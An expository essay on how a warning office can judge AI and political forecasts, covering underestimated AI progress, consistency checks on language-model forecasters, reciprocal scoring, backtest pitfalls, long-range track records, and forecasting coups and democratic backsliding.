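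The wording of the question explains some of the low forecasts. Mayland took "solved" to mean that the Clay institute had accepted the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so he gave only 2% for 2027. That forecast will probably earn an excellent Brier score, although AI solved the problem in 2026. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. In December 2026 the prizes remained unclaimed, and OpenAI had said it would not seek one.

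Official recognition can come years after an event, so a warning office should ask forecasters when the event itself will happen. If a water regulator asks when a government agency will confirm that an AI has attacked a utility without human help, even an accurate forecast may give a date long after the first attack.

### Why the forecasts came out too slow

Progress on AI benchmarks sped up in 2024. In early 2025, forecasters had to guess whether the faster trend would last or progress would slow to its earlier rate. Todd writes that his forecasts were often halfway between the two, while progress stayed on the faster trend. Assuming a return to the average is sound for many things, such as a football team's winning streak, but less so for a technology whose funding and computing power keep growing.

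A modest error in the growth rate can move a date by years. For a quantity that doubles at a steady pace:

Waiting time = doubling time × log₂(danger threshold / current level)

Suppose today's models can complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person 2 hours, and the water regulator's engineers believe that a model able to do 32-hour tasks could disable a utility unaided. Going from 2 to 32 takes four doublings. If the length doubles every 6 months, models cross the threshold in 24 months, in December 2028. A forecaster who assumes half the growth rate has it doubling every 12 months and gives December 2030. (The numbers are invented.)

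Suppose replacing the utilities' old control software takes 18 months. A regulator who starts at once finishes in June 2028, six months before models cross the threshold. A regulator who trusts the slow forecast and plans to finish by December 2030 starts in June 2029, six months after models cross it.

Updating the forecast helps only if the forecaster also updates the growth rate. Suppose the length of task that models can do doubles every six months, and the forecaster measures it every month but keeps assuming 12 months per doubling. The forecast wait is then always twice the real one. A regulator that needs 18 months to prepare starts in March 2028, when the forecast wait is 18 months but the real one is nine, and finishes nine months late. Officials could have noticed the error sooner, because the forecast date would have moved a month earlier every month. A good forecast moves in both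 directions as news arrives, so if it keeps moving the same way, the forecaster is probably missing something.

Exponential growth also misleads people. When a score doubles at a steady rate, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, as Todd points out, but someone who has just seen a gain of two points tends to expect about two more. This explains only part of why forecasters underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Epoch AI gives a best score of 24% at the start of 2025, counting OpenAI's o3 model, and 40.7% at the end. A score can't keep doubling once it nears 50%, so it makes more sense to track the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, which grew by a factor of about 2.2 during the year. The same growth in 2026 would have brought the score to about 60% by December. Models reached 94% by September, so even a forecaster who had correctly extended the 2025 trend would have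 predicted too little progress.

Some forecasters started from old data. The 2025 survey asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by that December the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Measured as a ratio, the old figure accounts for about half of the error. Language models are prone to the same mistake, but the software around them can fetch the latest figure before they forecast.

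### Forecasters who did better

Company leaders did fairly well in Todd's scoring. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression. Of five high-profile predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about a mathematical olympiad gold came true. The failed predictions include Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

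The two results differ partly because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger but not under Todd's rule. The ledger also covers the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most exaggerated. Company leaders have information from unreleased models that outsiders lack, but they also benefit from excitement about their products. A warning office could sensibly treat the dates they forecast as the early end of a range.

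People who extended trends also did well. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. It describes AI progress step by step until AI automates AI research. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, according to an assessment by its makers that Todd cites, so developments it put 12 months away would take about 13 to 17 months. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

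In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the median of all the forecasts didn't clearly beat it. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, which favours such algorithms. Still, extrapolating a trend takes almost no effort, so a warning office should do it alongside every AI forecaster and ask for an explanation when the two forecasts differ.

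Forecasts that extend a benchmark trend can be too early about what AI does in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that forecasters derive from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's. Real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback than a benchmark. Hacking may be closer to the benchmarks, because an attacker learns quickly whether a break-in has worked. The benchmark trend may therefore be a better guide to when AI could attack a water utility than to when it could run a laboratory.

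Alexander reports that some experts deny AI is a special case, and the record gives them some support. A few surprises account for many of the misses, and the 2025 survey's forecasts were close on most benchmarks. Good forecasters also disagree about AI. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, noted that his group of successful short-term forecasters expected much more change from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its tournament. In that tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risks. Officials therefore cannot rely on a good general record to decide whose AI forecast to believe.

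### Political developments

Better methods for predicting technology may not help forecasters predict politics. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical progress, which they could predict by extending a line on a logarithmic chart. Nardo expects politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture to increasingly decide how AI turns out, and says forecasters have a worse record in these areas.

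Cleo Nardo's main example is a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the size of the largest training run in 2024. He wrongly predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, and he now says he was probably wrong that AI persuasion would shift people's political views. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake when it forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

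This evidence comes mostly from one forecaster and his colleagues, but other results agree with it. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. An earlier analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

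In these cases, people underestimated the technology and overestimated how much would change around it. An official who moved every AI forecast earlier because benchmark results came sooner than expected would make the political forecasts less accurate.

Forecasts of both AI capabilities and political events matter for warning of an AI-enabled seizure of power. The plotters need AI that can replace the soldiers and clerks who might refuse, and they need a political opening. AI forecasters have their best record on events of the next few months. They could handle some of Nardo's open questions at that range, such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI. A warning office could use them for such questions and rely on measured trends to judge what the technology can do. People who have forecast AI well have not shown that they can predict political openings years ahead.

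### Current forecasts and the time they leave

In LEAP's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defines this as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. If this happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)). Multiplying the 80% and 25% chances gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. That figure is more useful than the median date for planning precautions that take a decade.

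METR's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the round began, and the panel's median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that pace, doubling about every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert forecast that it would do so in 2030. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, but a gap of more than two years suggests that many experts assumed the trend would soon weaken. Superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the public expected 2037.

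On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. This one new model accounted for most of the growth that the experts expected by December.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel raised its estimates of the impact AI will have by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did. Superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than experts in the 2022 tournament, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks and reach general intelligence sooner than experts did.

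In its ninth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel forecast the dangers themselves, including a catastrophe caused directly by AI, losses from cybercrime, and democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies. Forecasters who expect a capability too late will also expect the dangers that depend on it too late. An expert who thinks models will first manage eight-hour tasks in 2030 has little reason to expect AI to run a long hacking campaign by itself in 2028. Officials who ask for the chance of an AI-run attack should also ask what the forecaster assumes models will be able to do by then, and check that assumption against the latest tests.

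A warning office can also measure the delay directly. For each capability that models have reached, staff would divide the predicted wait by the actual wait. If the typical ratio were two, a forecast of 24 months would mean planning for 12. The calculation has to include capabilities that models have not reached by their forecast dates, because leaving them out would favor early arrivals and make the correction too large.

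The office would have to recalculate the ratio often. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025. Other forecasters may also be correcting their mistakes, in which case an adjustment based on the errors of 2025 would make officials act too early. Acting early does little harm when the action is patching software, which utilities need to do anyway. But if officials impose a ban or an emergency shutdown a year too soon, they could lose the trust they need for the next warning.

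## Checking long-range warnings before their outcomes are known

Nobody can score a forecast about 2030 until 2030, and even then one outcome is weak evidence about whether a small probability was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a water regulator a 2% chance of a wave of AI-run attacks by the end of 2030, and another gives 5%. If no wave comes, the first forecaster gave that outcome 98% and the second gave it 95%, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.03 to 1. If a wave does come, the evidence favours the second by 2.5 to 1, but it arrives years after the regulator needed it.

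### How many outcomes a direct check needs

Scoring many forecasts together helps, but slowly. Suppose a forecaster has put 2% on each of many different events, and the regulator suspects that such events really happen 5% of the time. The regulator accepts a 5% risk of condemning a forecaster who is right, and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose events happen at the higher rate. The standard approximation for the number of resolved questions is:

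n = ((1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) / (0.05 − 0.02))² ≈ 190

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. About four of the 190 events will happen if the forecaster is right, and nine or ten if the true rate is 5%. An exact calculation, which allows for events coming in whole numbers, puts the number of questions needed at about 225. An office with 20 such questions resolving each year would wait more than nine years to reach even 190.

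The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI risk mostly aren't. If a developer released a model that could hack without help, attacks on water utilities, hospitals and banks would all become more likely at once. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then n questions carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.05, 190 questions are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and adding more questions can't raise that above 20. Waiting for outcomes is therefore not enough to verify a small probability, so a warning office has to look for indirect evidence.

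### Probabilities that have to fit together

Some errors show up at once, because certain probabilities contradict each other. The chances of an event and of its opposite must add up to 100%. An event is at least as likely by a later deadline as by an earlier one, and it can't be likelier than something it requires. Suppose an AI forecaster gives the regulator the answers in the second column:

| AI agents cut off service at... | Forecast | Repaired by averaging | Repaired if the model misread two questions |
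|---|---|---|---|
| one or more utilities by the end of 2028 | 6% | 6.3% | 6% |
| one or more utilities by the end of 2030 | 5% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| ten or more utilities by the end of 2028 | 8% | 6.3% | 0.5% |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance that an attack will cut off service at one or more utilities by the end of 2028, a 5% chance of such an attack by the end of 2030, and an 8% chance that ten or more utilities will lose service by the end of 2028. Any two of these forecasts contradict each other. An attack by the end of 2028 is also an attack by the end of 2030, so the 2030 probability can't be lower than the 2028 one. Ten utilities can't lose service unless at least one does, so the probability for ten by 2028 can't be higher than the probability for at least one by either date.

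The smallest change that restores the right order, measured by squared differences, sets all three probabilities to their average. This removes the contradiction, but the resulting forecast is strange because it implies that an attack on one utility always spreads to ten and that a first attack can't come in 2029 or 2030.

It is better to find out what went wrong. The model may have read the second question as covering only 2029 and 2030, in which case the chance of an attack by 2030 is 1 − 0.94 × 0.95, or 10.7%. It may also have read the third as asking how likely ten failures are once one has happened, in which case the chance of ten failures is 0.06 × 0.08, or 0.5%. But perhaps the 8% came from careful research and the other two answers from hasty runs. Then those two must rise to at least 8%, and an official whose threshold for acting is 8% would act. The forecaster can't tell from the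 arithmetic which correction is right, so has to answer all three questions again, side by side.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built automatic tests from ten consistency rules. They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster. For example, if a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bettor could bet against both at those odds and profit whoever wins.

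The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which suits forecasts of catastrophe. For an event and its opposite, it rates answers of 2% and 93% about six times as bad as answers of 50% and 45%, though both pairs add up to 95%.

The language models tested, all from 2024, were often inconsistent. When asked for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%, OpenAI's o1-mini gave answers at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60% in more than half of cases. In 18–27% of cases, it gave an event a clearly higher probability than something the event implied.

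More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the consistency rule. It was strongest for the conditional probability rule, under which the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from prediction platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. General ability explains part of the pattern, since the models' error rates on a general knowledge test also had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores.

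When the researchers adjusted one model's answers to fit a consistency rule, it became more consistent on that rule but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the tests. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on old news made its long-term predictions more consistent, which is encouraging but does not show that they became more accurate.

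Failing a consistency check is a good reason to rerun a forecast, but passing is only weak evidence that the forecast is right. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 such checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and researchers can then test whether consistency predicted accuracy over several years.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question nobody will ever score. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting people with strong forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast comes to the other group's median, which organisers can measure straight away. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to match its median is to do the same and report an honest answer.

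Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers doesn't guarantee careful forecasts. If everyone expected everyone else to answer zero, answering zero would earn the best score. The method needs some participants who will forecast carefully regardless of what they expect others to answer, and others who know that such people are taking part.

In June 2021 the researchers tested the incentive on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people from an online survey panel to forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather, for the end of that month. They told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, a second that prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that prizes would go to people drawn at random.

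On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the people predicting the superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as those rewarded for accuracy (−0.52 and −0.53). Both groups did better than the group given random prizes (−0.34). On a second measure, which used the whole range each person gave, the people predicting the superforecasters' forecasts did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

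This test was easier for the method than a question about 2050 would be. The superforecasters whose forecasts served as the target were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, on events less than a month away. A panel that forecasts an AI catastrophe has no comparable incentive to be accurate, and its median could be ten times too low without affecting anyone's prize.

Two skilled groups can also agree because they share a mistake. In the summer of 2020 the researchers had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters judge policies against Covid under reciprocal scoring. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). The participants' median forecast for US Covid deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.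 In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the differences were small.

For AI risk, the method's worst flaw is that it penalises private knowledge. A forecaster who has seen a document the other group hasn't will score better by ignoring it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But if the document describes an unreported incident inside an AI company, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning about it, the chance that all 50 miss it is 95%.

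When forecasters are scored on how well they predict another group's forecasts, the score also depends on who is in that group. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, specialists rated the long-run threat from AI higher than superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, changed neither group's forecasts much. An AI forecaster trained to predict the superforecasters would learn to give lower risks than one trained to predict the specialists. Using copies of a single model as both groups would be even worse, because they would repeat each other's errors. An office that wants to score AI forecasters this way should pair them with people, or with systems built on different models.

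Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for judging arguments than for judging probabilities. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using it to judge how insightful an explanation is, or how much a question would reveal. No outcome will ever settle these judgments, so it matters less how reciprocal scores compare with real accuracy scores.

### Replaying the past

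In a backtest, a system "forecasts" past events from what people knew beforehand, so its forecasts can be scored immediately against real outcomes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe flaws in backtests that tend to inflate AI systems' scores. They found these flaws in several published test sets, but do not prove that the flaws inflated any particular result.

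A question's inclusion in a test can reveal its answer. Suppose a tester in December 2026 collects questions from 2024 that have already resolved, and one asks whether an AI agent will break into a water utility before 2035. It can have resolved this early only if the answer is yes, so a model can get it right without forecasting if it uses the fact that all the questions have resolved. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set had resolved early, and at least 10% of another set were trivial for a similar reason. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed, but that removes most long-range questions, which are the ones a warning office most wants to test.

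Questions that a tester writes afterwards from news reports have another bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such set, even simple classifiers could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions. One question asked whether a body would turn up in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. A backtest on AI incidents would have the same flaw if it asked about the Hugging Face breach using details known only in hindsight, because the forecaster would not have to think of the question, which was the hardest part of the job.

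Date-limited searches also leak information about later events, so Chandak and colleagues used fixed news archives. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October. Other leaks are harder to filter out. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about US politics, apparently because the search engine's ranking reflected the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Even fixed archives may have this problem if a modern search program ranks the articles.

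A model's training data may also run past its stated cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one GPT-4o model. When researchers told the model that its knowledge ran to November, it described the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. This may have been a guess, because people were already discussing a visit in October. A gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test question removes most of this risk.

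A backtest can cover only the period after the model's knowledge ends, which is a matter of months for a model whose training text stops in spring 2026. Testing a four-year forecast would require a model whose knowledge stopped by 2022, and its score would be weak evidence about newer models. Backtests can compare versions of a system on short-range questions, but they can't yet show whether the best current systems forecast well over several years.

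Even without leaks, choosing the system with the best backtest can reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on whether AI progress speeds up, and the odds are even. A forecaster that says 50% each time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One that answers as if faster progress were certain scores 0 or 1. If ten systems enter and half treat each outcome as certain, five will score 0 and beat any forecaster that said 50%. A tester can expose this by running backtests over several separate periods, each with its own starting date.

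Average scores can also hide skill at forecasting rare events. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare-event question perfectly but knows nothing about the rest averages about 0.125 (lower is better). A second forecaster knows nothing about the rare events but scores 0.15 on the even-odds questions, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. The second forecaster's average is better, at about 0.10, though a warning office would much prefer the first. The office should therefore score rare events separately.

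The regulator should also have a person check each rare event recorded as a yes. If an automated checker wrongly marks 3% of non-events as having happened, events with a true chance of 2% will appear to happen about 5% of the time, which is the same gap the regulator needed 190 questions to detect.

### What a good short-term record is worth

The remaining option is to trust long-range forecasts from forecasters who do well on short-range ones. The most direct evidence comes from a small study that Philip Tetlock began in 1988. He asked specialists and other forecasters how likely particular countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked again and added questions about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*,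 after the last deadline passed in 2022.

Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Each extra year added about 0.002 to the Brier score on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders. Some of that growth is automatic, because more happens in 25 years than in five. Only one of the 42 nuclear events in the questions happened within five years, and five happened within 25. A forecaster who knew only those rates would have scored 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25. That rise of about 0.08 is roughly twice the forecasters' own, so their advantage over the base rate on nuclear weapons was larger for longer forecasts.

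Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other forecasters (average scores of 0.034 against 0.057, where lower is better), and the researchers found that they had a clear advantage over simple rules at 10 and 25 years. Specialists in border disputes were no more accurate than other forecasters (0.097 against 0.092), and errors on that subject grew faster. This suggests that skill at short-range forecasts on a subject can carry over to longer ones. But the study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, unlike AI capabilities.

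The forecasters also tended to raise their risk estimates too little for longer periods. At a steady yearly risk of f, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so a 1% yearly risk comes to 63% over a century. Most forecasts of 10% or more for the first five years rose too slowly after that. An office can run this check on an AI forecaster and ask for a reason whenever the cumulative risk seems to stop growing.

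A good forecasting record proves little about catastrophes. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if any had been. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks, since it heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that happens. For the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same estimate, 40% and 42%, so even a reliable ranking of the groups would not have narrowed it.

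Other evidence on the accuracy of people's long-range forecasts is thin. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviewed studies of past forecasts and found the studies too flawed to show much. One forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast gave no probability or range, so nobody can tell whether it was a good one. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that users of Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site for recording predictions, overestimated the chance that events would happen. The bias seemed to grow with the time left until the outcome. Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI progress, so applying the same correction to all long-range forecasts would make some of them worse.

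The evidence on AI forecasters covers much shorter periods. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested language models on prediction-market events and found that their accuracy generally improved as the outcome approached. Some models beat the market when the event was further off, but the market adjusted to late news faster and was the most accurate near the end. The test used intervals as short as three hours, so it mostly measures how quickly models react to news.

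*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether good calibration on short-term, precise questions extends to distant, loosely defined ones. The Forecasting Research Institute expects the next set of questions from its 2022 tournament to resolve in 2030, which will allow the first comparison of the same people's accuracy on short- and medium-range forecasts.

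A good short-term record is better evidence of long-range skill if it includes many questions on the same subject and that subject changes slowly. It is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a first-ever catastrophe, and weaker still if the danger depends on what future models can do.

Splitting a long forecast into periods shows how much of it the forecaster's track record covers. If an AI forecaster gives a 5% chance of a wave of attacks over four years, and the risk is steady, the first six months account for about 0.6 percentage points, roughly an eighth. If models become better at hacking each year, the share is even smaller. A strong record on six-month questions supports that part of the forecast, but the rest depends on assumptions that no one has yet been able to score. The office should ask for those assumptions in writing, along with events in the next six months that would show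 they were wrong.

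## Forecasting what its planners conceal

Events in the next six months can test a forecaster's assumptions only if outsiders can see them. People who plan a coup, build a data centre in secret or misuse an AI model try to hide what they are doing.

Coups are much harder to forecast than elections. An election has a date, polls, plenty of precedents and an official count, and the candidates campaign openly. Coups are rare, so forecasters have few past cases from which to estimate a base rate, and plotters hide the most telling evidence. Plotters can also react to a forecast. Officers who read that a coup is likely in March can wait until June or give up, and if they give up, there may never be an outcome to score. Secret AI projects and covert misuse of AI present the same difficulties.

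### Coups

Statistical models avoid the problem of hidden intentions by identifying the conditions that preceded past coups and ranking countries by how closely they match. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) forecasts unexpected changes of leader that break a country's own laws and conventions, including successful coups. Its monthly data cover up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014, about 26,000 country-months, and include only 45 cases, or about one in every 590 country-months. The team built several models, each on a different theme, and combined them according to how accurate each was and how much it added to the others. The models also accounted for countries with no real risk, so that decades of calm in Norway would not distort the estimate for Mali.

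CoupCast, which Curtis Bell developed at the non-profit One Earth Future, combined a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, with a set of regression models. The regression models were trained on data from 1950 to 1974, predicted 1975, and repeated the process a year at a time up to the present. The two methods together were much more accurate than either alone, and in 2021 the system predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali. Such correct predictions are hard to judge without a count of the false alarms. The project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. Its current director, Jonathan Powell of the University of Kentucky, planned a relaunch for spring 2025, so a government that relied on CoupCast would have needed a second source.

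Another project updates its forecasts of political violence every month, and one of its main inputs is the mix of topics in millions of news articles. This should help it predict when violence will break out, because news changes within days, while a country's income or type of government may not change for years.

Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* reports results for a model of coup risk tested on about 1,500 country-years, 18 of which contained a coup attempt. For a randomly chosen pair of country-years, one with an attempt and one without, the model gave the higher risk to the one with the attempt 81% of the time. But the great majority of its alarms were false. As the alarm threshold moved from strict to lax, the average share of alarms that were right was 4.7%, about four times the 1.2% expected from guessing.

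For the same reason, even the riskiest countries get low probabilities. Andreas Beger and Michael Ward's forecasts for 2017, published on the politics site Good Authority, gave Burundi the highest chance of a coup attempt, at 12%, and Turkey, where a coup had failed the year before, 10%. A student project at the London School of Economics found that a coup in the past five years adds about ten percentage points to a country's predicted risk. It also found that stronger judicial limits on the executive are associated with a higher risk. The models are useful for ranking countries, but they do not show what causes coups, so this finding is not a reason to weaken the courts.

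Base rates also change over time. In 2019 The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called coups extremely rare and getting rarer. Soldiers have since seized power in Mali, Niger, Gabon and Madagascar, among other countries.

Human forecasters have the same trouble. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, the final forecast from 95 people was a 28% chance of a coup within six months, and in 2025 an elite army unit took over Madagascar. If Africa's 54 countries had shared the risk equally, each would have had about a 0.6% chance. Questions about a whole continent resolve yes often enough to score forecasters, but this forecast would have given an embassy in Madagascar no reason to act.

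### What an alarm is worth

A hypothetical AI forecaster that does better than these models watches 200 countries for five years, or 1,000 country-years, 1% of which contain a coup attempt. It raises an alarm in 80% of the country-years with an attempt and 5% of those without one.

| | Coup attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| No alarm | 2 | 940.5 | 942.5 |
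| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The chance of a coup attempt after an alarm is:

P(attempt | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

About six alarms in seven are false, because quiet cases outnumber real ones 99 to 1 and 5% of the quiet cases trigger an alarm. An alarm still raises the estimated probability from 1% to 14%, and its absence lowers it to 0.2%. Whether 14% justifies action depends on how much harm the action would do if the alarm were false. An embassy could reasonably check its evacuation plan, but a president who arrested the generals named in every alarm would mostly be arresting innocent people.

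Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few plots. Catching every attempt would raise the share of alarms that are right from 14% to 17%, while instead cutting false alarms from 5% of quiet cases to 1% would raise it to 45%. A second alarm of the same quality from an independent source would raise the chance of a real plot from 14% to about 72%, but two AI forecasters that read the same newspapers are not independent. If the base rate were one in a thousand, which is a high estimate for an AI-enabled coup in an established democracy, a single alarm would be right only 1.6% of the time.

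Successful warnings make the record look even worse. If governments that received an alarm stopped half of the plots, only four of the 57.5 alarms would precede a coup attempt, and a critic could conclude that the system was right 7% of the time. The operators should therefore check old alarms for plots later revealed by trials, defectors or memoirs. They can't rely on a government's claim that it stopped a plot, because rulers also invent plots to justify arrests.

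### Power grabs in a democracy

An elected leader can also take power gradually, through steps, many of them public. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) describes a Metaculus index of 39 such steps that opened in December 2025. Each step is a forecasting question asked separately for 2025–26 and 2027–28. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch compared the forecasts of 568 political scientists on six of these questions with those of Metaculus users and the AI forecasters Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

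| Event in the United States | Period | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent | 2027–28 | 46–61% |
| Espionage Act charges against a journalist | 2027–28 | 13–30% |
| President suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court | 2027–28 | 4–11% |
| Officials block or remove a nominee for statewide office from the ballot | 2025–26 | 2–5% |
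| Two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator refuse to concede | after the 2026 elections | Experts 14%, Metaculus 17%, AI 26–42% |
| President or another executive official tells federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 2027–28 | Metaculus 45%, experts and AI 11–24% |

Bright Line Watch corrected the experts' forecasts for pessimism, because in earlier surveys they had tended to give bad events too high a probability. It fitted a curve relating their past median forecasts to how often the events happened, then moved each new median to the matching point on the curve. This is sensible as long as conditions are similar to those when the group collected the data. If attacks on democratic institutions have become more common, a correction based on calmer years will make the forecasts too low. Eleven of the 37 events that the index still covered for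 2025–26 had already happened by August 2026.

Four of those eleven happened before the index opened. Metaculus users did well on most of the other seven. The five events they rated most likely all happened, but they missed two that they had given chances of 13% and 7%.

The two misses are the most interesting results in the comparison because two of the AI forecasters, FutureSearch and Preseen, had found that the events had already happened. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed on 20 January to run for the House of Representatives. FutureSearch gave the event a 99% probability and Preseen 100%, while Mantic gave it 24% and Metaculus users 7%. The other question was about a large government contract for a firm that had given money to a group linked to the president.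 FutureSearch and Preseen cited contracts that seemed to qualify and gave 92% and 97%. Metaculus resolved both questions as yes.

Evidence of Lacore's candidacy had been public for more than five months, but the people forecasting the question had missed it. An AI forecaster that reads widely can find facts that are obscure rather than secret. A warning office could have one review its open questions every week to look for such facts.

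A person would need to check the findings. In four other cases, at least one of the AI forecasters gave a high probability because of evidence that Bright Line Watch judged insufficient. For example, Preseen gave a 98% probability that a state had repealed its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, when Metaculus users gave 3%. In another case, the AI forecasters' evidence led Metaculus to annul a question about merger approvals. The question misdescribed the roles of two agencies, and resolving it would have required non-public information about when they were involved.

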